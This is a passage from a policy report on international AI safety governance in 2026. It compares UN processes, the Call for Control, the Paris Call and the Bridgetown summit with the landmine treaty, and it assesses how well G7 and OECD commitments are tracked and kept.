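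The thematic session on safety produced a more practical proposal. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Countries would keep their own laws but agree, before the next dialogue, on shared terms, comparable risk categories, similar documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages. They could later work towards accepting one another's test results.

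A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, said his firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found that similar words referred to different duties. Under one international standard, he said, transparency means being able to explain how a model works, whereas the EU's law requires records and system logs as evidence. A company could therefore comply with one but not the other. Japan's Yoichi Iida was more hopeful. His government had compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with a South-East Asian framework and found far more overlap than gaps.

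Besides the online hub of AI projects, the UN presented a catalogue of its own work. That work is scattered, and only 87 of the 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body. A ministry looking for help may have to approach several agencies that don't know what the others are doing.

In September, Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed next steps in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They wanted the UN to assemble a baseline for safety from existing texts, such as the Seoul commitments and the G7 code. They also asked for a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to attend, like the one for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Both would be cheap, and the baseline would have the added advantage of bringing the companies' Seoul promises before governments that had no say in them.

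### A panel that gives evidence but no advice

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years. Guterres's staff and two UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 applications, and Guterres recommended 40 candidates to the General Assembly. The rules allowed no more than two members of the same nationality, so the United States and China could have at most four seats between them.

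The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus. The Assembly's approval of a new body evidently doesn't guarantee that the largest AI power will support it later.

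The members chose as co-chairs the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They produced a preliminary report in about six weeks. Its examples include a translation system that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a highly secure operating system. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern", meaning the minimum that all 40 members could agree on.

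The report recommends no policies. Bengio told governments that policy was their role, and Ressa said that telling people what to do was not the panel's mandate. The founding resolution asks for assessments that, much like the IPCC's, are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs reasoned that recommendations would politicise the evidence. A government that disliked one recommendation would have a reason to attack the science behind all of them.

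This restraint has limits. In the same speech, Bengio said that in his opinion the current path was "seriously dangerous", and the panel's presentation ended with "Please act". Delegates almost certainly understood what the co-chairs wanted. The restraint also leaves a gap, because no UN body is responsible for turning the findings into options for governments. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay complained that the scientists and diplomats work separately, and asked for a formal channel between them before the next dialogue.

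Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues questioned the panel's independence two days after the presentation. The title of their article, as listed by Tanner and colleagues, says that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence", which is a narrower charge than saying that someone controls the panel. Dignum had moderated a session at the dialogue the day before and had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so it would be hard to dismiss her as an opponent of the UN process.

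There are grounds for concern about the panel's independence. Its members include people from the industry, as Ressa acknowledged. Song Haitao, who presented its chapter on governance, used the occasion to praise China's work with the UN to help developing countries, at least according to the interpreters. Before the article appeared, Ressa had defended the panel by saying that its members "answered to no government and no organization". Guterres had said at the panel's first meeting that it would be independent even of the UN, according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*.

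Both replies are assurances that outsiders can't check. Panel members have to disclose conflicts of interest, so publishing those disclosures along with reviewers' comments would be more convincing. Excluding everyone from industry would remove one source of doubt, but the panel would lose people who have worked inside frontier companies.

Governments also have less control over the panel than over the IPCC. They approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The AI panel needs only its own members' agreement, which is partly why it could report so quickly, but it also means that no government has accepted the report's conclusions.

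### One more meeting

The panel's mandate runs into 2029, but the General Assembly has scheduled only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the meeting organised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out this mismatch. The Assembly meant the dialogue to be annual, so it may well extend it when governments review the Global Digital Compact, also in 2027. If it doesn't, there will be no dialogue at which to discuss the panel's third report.

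The May meeting matters more than the first because it should involve some negotiation. López told reporters that the Geneva summary and the panel's report would be the basis for "common understandings" on AI governance, which member states are to decide in 2027. Governments will have to agree on the wording, although it will not be legally binding. The UN's page for the 2027 dialogue shows the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who are apparently the new co-chairs. An organiser with, for example, a draft definition of a serious AI incident should send it to the co-chairs well before May.

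### The Security Council

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every government to license large data centres. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

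The Security Council has discussed AI since July 2023, mainly in connection with war and international security. Its first meeting on AI safety, on 23 September 2026, was a briefing, where members give speeches. Kratsios warned there against a drift towards global governance, which suggests that the United States would have vetoed anything stronger. For now, the Council is useful mainly for getting the permanent members to state their positions in public.

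The Security Council can also discuss military AI, which the mandates of the dialogue and the panel exclude. At an open debate on 24 November, Guterres called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons and said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also told the Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

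In September, the UN Secretary-General told reporters that the countries at the frontier of AI should establish contact, exchange information and agree on some common guard rails, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). So even he thinks part of the work has to happen among a few governments. He still wants a framework for everyone, and at Bridgetown he asked member states to develop one within a year, Xinhua reported.

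### Presidents and chief executives on one commission

The AI for Good Global Commission is the UN system's most direct attempt to involve AI companies. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Bogdan-Martin of the ITU launched it on 2 July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include leaders from Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, the heads of several UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

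The commission is modelled on an older UN commission that promotes broadband. It first met on 8 July and made connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. That work is worthwhile, and it would also bring the companies new customers. The companies are members of the commission, so it is unlikely to propose a rule that would cost them money by delaying a model's release. It also has no authority over the companies or the governments.

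It does give small countries unusual access. The president of Namibia would normally struggle to get a meeting with the head of Nvidia. Four of the eight governments named above, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore, were also among the first to sign the Call for Control. They could ask the executives on the commission for something specific, such as an emergency contact for foreign governments at each company.

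### When to choose the UN

An organiser can test a proposed rule with four questions:

1. Does the rule fail if many countries stay out?
2. Can governments carry it out themselves, without forcing a foreign company to do anything?
3. Would it still be worth having if the United States refused to take part?
4. Can it wait until at least May 2027 for a non-binding text, and perhaps until the early 2030s for a treaty?

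The UN is a good choice if all four answers are yes. If only the fourth is no, a smaller group should start now and bring its work to the UN later.

Incident reporting, which needs wide membership from the start, falls into this second category. Missing American developers' reports would be a serious loss, but the other reports would still be useful. Waiting for a treaty would be a mistake, because incidents are already happening. A dozen willing countries could try out a common reporting form in early 2027 and offer it to the new co-chairs as a draft for the common understandings.

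Testing before release fails the first two questions, though the UN can still help with shared definitions and tests in more languages. A liability rule also fails the first question.

A limit on training passes the first question but fails the third. If it went to the General Assembly first, a large majority would probably vote for it and the United States would probably refuse to accept it. The UN would become much more useful if the United States and China had already agreed on a limit between themselves. The Assembly could then endorse the limit and give other governments a say in how it works, and the Security Council could make it binding on countries that had never signed, unless Russia, France or the United Kingdom vetoed it.

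## Holding a one-off conference

An organiser who can't wait for the UN can hold a one-off conference. The best precedent is the Ottawa process, in which governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines 14 months after being challenged to do so. Three efforts on AI in autumn 2026 borrowed parts of the method, but none set out to write a treaty.

### From a challenge to a treaty

Governments had first tried the UN, where in May 1996 they finished revising the landmine rules in a convention on conventional weapons. The talks ran by consensus, so countries that wanted to keep anti-personnel mines could block a ban, and the revised rules only restricted the mines. That October Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Fifty took part and 24 more sent observers. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed the meeting on 5 October by inviting them all back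 to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. No draft treaty existed yet, and Axworthy hadn't cleared the deadline with Canada's closest allies, several of which were annoyed.

A core group of about a dozen governments then did the work. It included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the first draft, and 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. In Brussels in June, 97 governments signed a declaration calling for a total ban that year. Only governments that endorsed the declaration could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo in September, though others could watch.

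Governments therefore had to accept the aim before they could bargain over the wording. The Oslo rules also let a two-thirds majority settle disputes, so no single government could hold up the text. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The others refused, and President Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign. The negotiators adopted the treaty the next day.

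The Council of Europe's negotiators made the opposite choice on their AI convention and gave the United States the weaker clause on private companies that it wanted. The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it so far.

In Ottawa that December, 122 governments signed the landmine treaty, and it took effect on 1 March 1999 after 40 had ratified it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, had lobbied governments throughout and sat in on the Oslo talks. It shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

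### Whether it mattered that the major powers stayed out

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, and North and South Korea have never joined. Sceptics said from the start that a ban without the biggest producers and stockpilers would be mostly symbolic.

Supporters reply that even the outsiders changed their behaviour. Adam Bower makes this case in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), and there is a fair amount of evidence for it. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, including 3.4 million in Belarus at the EU's expense. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Some of these changes had other causes, since several long wars ended in those years and the United States had already banned exports in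 1992.

The war in Ukraine has strengthened the sceptics' case. Russia has laid mines there on a large scale since 2022, and recorded casualties worldwide were back above 5,000 in 2023. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. On the whole, the treaty did a lot to reduce harm from members' own mines but rather little to reduce harm from mines laid by non-members.

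The method that produced the Ottawa landmine treaty would be hard to copy for AI. Nearly every government that signed in Ottawa could do something about mines at home, by destroying its stock, clearing fields or no longer buying them. But Kenya, for example, has no frontier model training to stop. Even if all of the roughly 190 non-frontier governments signed a ban on some kind of training, the American and Chinese companies could carry on as before.

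Disapproval might still have some effect on those companies, which need customers and staff. But a 1996 study for the Red Cross found that anti-personnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome of a war, so armies could give them up without losing much. Frontier models are worth far more to their owners. The method should work better for rules that the signatories can carry out themselves, such as incident reporting.

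### The Call for Control

Norway had already used the Ottawa method a second time, on cluster munitions. It held a conference in Oslo in February 2007, and 94 governments signed a treaty in December 2008. Norway and Finland's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched on 21 September 2026, is a much lighter instrument. The two governments published a finished text of about a page, with the first signatories listed, without holding a negotiating conference. They left it open for leaders of other countries to sign.

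The signatories, as listed by the President of the Republic of Finland, made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
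- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request brings back the thresholds that dropped off the summit agenda after Seoul, without proposing any. "Explore" is also a weak verb, since a government could satisfy it by holding a seminar.

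The request to companies sounds the firmest, but a company can only promise to test its own models, and it takes a government to require its competitors to test theirs. Most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese, and neither government signed. The signatories could require tests for models sold in their own countries, but they didn't promise to.

Five of the 20 states on the first list are outside the rich world: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Eleven of the 20 are European. None is from Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia or the Pacific islands. The text does call for evaluation that poorer countries can trust and for oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI. But it provides no money, and nobody in particular has to provide the expertise.

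Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch, perhaps counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed. She noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, about a dozen of them in the previous 60 days. At that pace, the call would need about eleven more months to reach 100. This is slow for a text that countries can endorse without giving anything up, and it suggests that nobody was working full-time to get signatures after the leaders left New York.

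### The Paris Call

President Macron instead brought governments and companies into the same meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), including the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and developers signed together.

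The official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. On 20 November, Global Issues reported 17 states and ten developers. Three days later, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica.

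Even the wording of the published copies differs. In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy doesn't mention verification in that sentence. Canada posted its copy about an hour before the French presidency did, so it may have used an earlier draft. But verification is a sensitive subject in these talks because it implies inspectors, and a government could later say it never agreed to the word.

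The signatories made three groups of commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and create a public repository for them.
- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support outside evaluation, and have ways to shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders.
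- They will share information on serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels protected from retaliation.

These are promises by the signatories about their own conduct, which is an advance on the Call for Control. The shutdown commitment matters because it covers unreleased models, and several of the incidents of summer 2026 happened inside companies' own tests, where no customer could have shut the model down. A small country can also quote the paragraph on cross-border damage when it asks for compensation.

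The qualifications weaken these commitments a good deal. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which a company could probably read as permission to go on as it is. Signatories also promise strict compliance with standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither. The shutdown mechanisms cover only operations within the developer's control, so they don't apply to copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards from these copies and say it is important to address that risk, but they don't promise to do anything about it.

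CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Josh Scott of BetaKit thought it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the United States and China. The signatories make nine commitments in the Dutch copy but set no date for any of them. On incidents, they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

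The American and Chinese governments stayed out, as did Google and Meta. Bessent attended but didn't sign, which fits the American habit of joining talks while rejecting global governance. The absence of Google and Meta is arguably a bigger practical loss, because an alert system will miss many incidents if two of the largest developers don't use it.

On the other hand, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were all on the Dutch list for Paris, though none of them had been on the first list for the Call for Control. France may have been absent in September because it was about to launch its own text. The United Kingdom and Japan may have preferred a document that their companies' partners had also accepted, or one that didn't mention a new international institution. Sierra Leone was the only African country and the only poor country on the Dutch list, although the text mentions making evaluations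 accessible to countries in different regions.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron proposed putting pressure on the absent companies by making agreement to the call's principles a condition for access to markets. France can't impose this alone, because the EU makes most of the rules for its single market. If the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom imposed it together, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to sign. But signing would be an easy way to gain access unless someone first turned the principles into duties that a regulator could check.

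### The Bridgetown summit

The government of Barbados and the UN co-hosted the third meeting in Bridgetown on 23 November. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) had reported the plan only 23 days earlier. The organisers expected about 150 people to attend in person or online. More than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts.

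The meeting put the concerns of small states first, which neither of the other efforts had done. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and languages. The summit closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, according to Xinhua's summary, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Governments without frontier AI ranked this first in the UN consultation, but here it is a request to donors with no sum or date.

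The most practical idea participants proposed was for governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. As a rough example, if each of the 15 full members of the Caribbean Community rented eight H100 GPUs all year at $3 an hour each, the region would pay about $3.2 million. But a ministry that adapts a model for its clinics might need the chips for only one week in four. A well-scheduled pool of 30 chips could then serve all 15 members for about $800,000, though some ministries would have to wait their turn.

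A pool needs rules on who uses it first, and the country that houses it could cut the others off. Neighbours that already share institutions can manage these problems. An organiser could offer a region such a pool within a year, but no one can say the same of the proposed Global Fund.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She described it as a condition of the sale, and a buyer can ask for such a contract term without a treaty. A single ministry in Bridgetown has little bargaining power with a company the size of Microsoft, but the Caribbean governments could agree on a standard clause and refuse to buy without it.

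The Paris shutdown commitment doesn't meet this demand because it leaves the developer in control of the shutdown, and neither meeting gave governments a way to ask a foreign company for one.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

At the summit, António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, it would give countries common safety measures, standards and testing methods, require a minimum level of openness, and put the most advanced models under independent evaluation and oversight. Every country would get help carrying it out. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year, which means by late November 2027.

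Accounts differ on what he asked governments to do within a year. Xinhua reported that he urged them to develop the framework, while allAfrica quotes him as saying that the call from Bridgetown was for them to "begin discussions" on one. Governments that dislike the idea will prefer the second version, because they could satisfy it with one meeting.

Guterres's term ends 38 days after he set the deadline, and his successor may not feel bound by it. He also told reporters that AI models must not develop faster than the capacity to control their safety. Taken literally, this would mean slowing development whenever testing fell behind, a measure that is not in any of the three texts.

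The framework has a plausible route through the UN's Global Dialogue, which meets in May 2027 and is already due to produce common understandings. Another route is the G20. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, Britain still planned to take AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 would bring in the American, Chinese and Indian governments, but most countries without frontier AI have no seat of their own there. The two routes could help each other if the same draft went to both.

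### The three efforts compared

All three took place within nine weeks. The table gives their main features.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Norway and Finland | France | Barbados and the UN |
| Drafting method | Finished text, open for endorsement | Joint text by governments and companies, then open for endorsement | No negotiated outcome planned; call issued at the close |
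| Size | 20 states and the European Commission at first, 32 states by 20 November | Six governments and ten companies at first, 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Over 250 participants |
| Firmest wording | Mandatory testing before release | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms | A risk framework within a year |
| Who would have to act | Mostly companies and UN members | The signatories | UN members and donors |
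| Follow-up | More endorsements, no date | A common evaluation framework, no date | A deadline in November 2027 |

The strength of the wording mostly depends on who has to carry it out. Norway and Finland could write "mandatory" because their co-signatories had no frontier companies and were asking others to act. The Paris text has OpenAI's and Anthropic's names on it, and its promises about outside testing are softer. The companies probably wanted the qualifications, though governments often add such phrases too. A very strong text that is signed very quickly may not require any of its signatories to act, so an organiser should check whether it does.

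Size is hard to compare, because 250 participants could come from 30 countries or 100. The Call for Control includes the most governments, but the Paris Call includes the developers, who would test and shut down models. Neither includes the two governments that could compel the developers to act.

The three efforts are at least not rivals. The Paris signatories cite the Call for Control as groundwork. In Bridgetown, Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which sounds like the Call for Control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Ranne had an interest in saying so, but Norway and Finland did act as a core group should when they both planned to send ministers to Barbados.

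### The organiser's choices, in order

Organisers first need to settle on a single request. Every government could answer yes or no to "Ban anti-personnel mines", and reporters could count the answers. The three AI texts contain well over a dozen requests between them. When a conference makes too many requests, participants give different accounts of it afterwards. After Bridgetown, the Finnish ministry said the main message was human-centred and well-governed AI, Xinhua emphasised investment, Guterres wanted a risk framework, and Mottley's kill switch was in the headlines.

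One request does come up at all three meetings. The Call for Control asks for shared reporting of serious incidents, the Paris signatories promise to work on it, and Guterres asked in Bridgetown for more openness about incidents and near misses. Governments without frontier AI can also do this themselves, so an organiser could ask them only to report serious AI incidents to one another on a common form.

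A single request can still come with something in return. When governments signed the landmine treaty, donors pledged around $500 million for clearing mines and helping victims, and the treaty gives members a right to seek help. The computing pools from Bridgetown could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement.

The next step is to form a core group, which should have perhaps eight to twelve governments from several regions, each with an official who can spend most of the year on it. Five governments were on the first lists for both the Call for Control and the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. They are an obvious start but include no government from Africa, Latin America or most of Asia. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Sierra Leone and Barbados have each signed or hosted one of the three efforts and would make the group much more representative. If the founders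 are still writing every draft and making every phone call after two months, the other governments are contributing only their names.

A host is credible if it already does what it asks of others. Canada destroyed its own stock of anti-personnel mines, apart from a few for training, before the signing ceremony. Norway and Finland have no frontier developer, so nobody can accuse them of protecting one, but they also have little to give up. France has Mistral, which signed the Paris Call but still had no full safety framework in July 2026, more than a year after promising one in Seoul.

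Barbados has another kind of credibility because it is exposed to AI but doesn't profit from any of the companies. It is a good place to launch a request from small states, but it can't offer much money or market access. It could fix that by sharing the work with a richer country, much as it shared the hosting with the UN.

The organiser then has to choose between open endorsement and negotiation. Open endorsement is fast and gives no government a veto, but people who had no part in writing a text feel little duty to carry it out. It has failed when signatures stop after a month or come only from governments that have nothing to do under the text. Negotiation involves those who have to act, but it takes longer and softens the wording. It is failing when each new draft adds another "where appropriate" or two official copies don't match.

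The landmine negotiators let any government endorse their aim in Brussels, and then negotiated the details only with the governments that had endorsed it. An organiser could do the same for AI incident reporting by publishing one sentence that commits governments to a common form by a certain date, inviting any government to sign it, and letting the signatories decide by a two-thirds vote what counts as a serious incident. Companies could comment and run trials of the form but shouldn't have a vote, since some of the reports will be about them. Governments that want to see the details before signing would be left out of the negotiations, but they could join afterwards.

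The last element is the deadline. Axworthy named a place and date for signing before there was a text, so every government knew the ceremony would go ahead whether or not it took part. Guterres has named a date, but not yet a place to sign or anyone to write the draft. In the landmine process, 111 governments had Austria's draft four months after Axworthy's challenge. The equivalent date for the AI framework is late March 2027. If no draft is circulating by then, the framework is very unlikely to be ready by November, and the core group should reduce the request to something it can finish.

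## Writing an action plan and checking that it is carried out

A draft framework could be circulating by late March 2027 and still contain nothing that anyone could check afterwards. An action plan avoids this if every step in it has five things:

1. Who does it: one named office. When thirty governments share a task, each can wait for the others.
2. By when: a calendar date.
3. With what money: a sum and a payer, or a statement that existing staff will do the work.
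4. Measured how: a result that a supporter and a critic would count in the same way.
5. Reviewed by whom: somebody outside the office that does the work, who publishes the findings.

### Three real promises

The table scores three promises on these five points, with 1 for a clear answer, ½ for a partial one and 0 for none. Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 agreed to create a public repository for their model test results. At Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders asked their cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" on frontier models "as appropriate", according to the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). A year earlier in Kananaskis, Canada, they had told the relevant ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025.

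| | Paris Call repository | G7 cyber group | G7 energy work plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | ½ (all signatories) | 1 | 1 |
| By when | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measure | ½ (contents left open) | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Ministers delivered the energy plan at a meeting in Toronto on 30 and 31 October 2025, two months early (Kirton, 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). That promise was easy to keep because officials already on the payroll only had to write a document. The repository is harder because somebody has to host it, pay for it and keep asking developers for results. The declaration, as published on Government.nl, lists only what the repository "could encompass", such as benchmarks and stress-test results, so an almost empty website would arguably fulfil the promise.

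A checkable version, invented here as an example, might read: "Norway will open the repository by 30 June 2027 and pay $500,000 a year to run it. Each developer will deposit its non-sensitive results within 30 days of releasing a model. The OECD will list the missing results every December." Some companies that signed the Paris wording might well refuse to sign this, and it is better for an organiser to learn that during drafting than two years later.

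### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 already has a system for monitoring how companies use a voluntary code. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code has 11 actions, including identifying risks, monitoring weaknesses after release, securing systems and marking where content comes from. In March 2024, ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor companies' use of the code. The OECD ran a trial with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened the reporting system on 7 February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American policy group CAIDP.

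Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an organisation answers questions about its practices, such as how it assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary and, according to the framework's page, open to organisations that develop, provide or use advanced AI.

The start was promising. Thirteen companies had committed to take part, and the first deadline was 15 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application*. All of them except Amazon were among the 17 organisations whose reports came out on 22 April. It probably helped that each company had promised by name, that anyone could see whose report was missing, and that a company could comply by describing what it already did.

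Growth then slowed, and only eight more organisations had reported by May 2026. On 28 May, the OECD (2026) launched a second version with a simpler form for small firms, separate questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI, and new material on AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The published list did not include Meta, any of the leading Chinese developers, or Anthropic, which had reported in the first round. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year and has set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis.

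The Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school also made pledges. Their reports may help similar organisations, but including them makes the total a poor measure of progress on frontier AI. An organiser should instead count the frontier developers that have filed a current report.

The larger weakness is that companies report on their own practices. A developer could report a careful testing procedure and then skip it before a rushed release, and no inspector would find out. In June 2025, CAIDP urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable rules, but they have not.

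G7 ministers welcomed the new version in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*. But Tanner and colleagues noticed that the leaders' texts from Évian, less than three weeks later, did not mention the Hiroshima process. Leaders had referred to it at each of the previous three summits. Reporting could continue because the OECD runs it, which is a good argument for making a permanent office responsible for maintaining any plan. Still, companies have less reason to fill in a long form if leaders have stopped asking for it.

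Other governments could supply some of the missing pressure on developers to report. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined the process's Friends Group, which supports the code. If their health services and tax offices bought models only from developers with a current report, developers would have a commercial reason to keep their reports up to date.

### How the G7 Research Group scores promises

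The G7 Research Group, a network of academics and students based at the University of Toronto, has checked G7 leaders' promises every year since 1996. Its *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 commitments that the group selected from the summit's 148. The group searched public sources for what the seven countries and the EU did about each one over the following year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts them to percentages, so that +1 is 100%, 0 is 50% and −1 is 0%.

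For example, leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI. Six members scored +1, and Japan and the United States scored 0. The average is 0.75, which converts to 88%. Canada's evidence would include a programme worth 174 million Canadian dollars over three years, reported in ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*. The conversion is generous to unfinished work, since eight members who had each begun a task and finished nothing would score 50%.

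Promises on AI score well on this scale. The four that the group assessed from summits between 2018 and 2023 averaged 92%, compared with 78% for promises on all subjects since the G7 began. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave a 2024 promise on AI in the workplace a score of 94%. Two AI promises from 2025, one on small businesses and one on energy, scored 88% each.

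Kirton, who directs the group, gives a figure of 91% for 2025 in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), but this averages six digital promises, several of them about quantum technology. His lower long-run figure of 74% appears to match Scott's figure in *G7 France* for 22 promises on digital subjects in general.

None of this shows that the G7 has made frontier AI safer. The 2025 promises were about using more AI, and Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained at the time that safety was mostly absent. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) also doesn't require proof that a summit caused a government to act, so a government that keeps a promise by chance can still count as complying. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect high scores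 like these from promises that ask for little change.

Two other scores from 2025 illustrate this. A promise to work with developing countries to close digital divides scored 94%, and almost any programme could count towards it. A promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a minimum set of criteria, scored 31%, and no member got full marks. The second promise was much easier to check, which probably helps explain its low score.

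The scores also show how quickly compliance can fall after an election. By December 2024, under President Biden, the United States had complied with 95% of its 2024 promises. By May 2025, under President Trump, its score on the same promises was 75%.

### Whether dates and named owners help

The evidence that promises with a date and an owner are kept more often is weak, and some evidence points the other way. In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 assessments of how G20 members had carried out 277 promises made between 2008 and 2018. Promises with a specific date scored about 15% lower than others, after adjusting for factors such as national income. Kirton and Rapson's explanation is that a date makes a promise harder to keep. A date also makes failure harder to hide, because a task without one can be reported as "in progress" indefinitely.

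Commitments with strong verbs such as "pledge" scored about 12% higher on compliance, and those on subjects that ministers also met about scored about 4% higher. But all the factors in the study together explained only about 7% of the variation, so compliance depends mostly on other factors.

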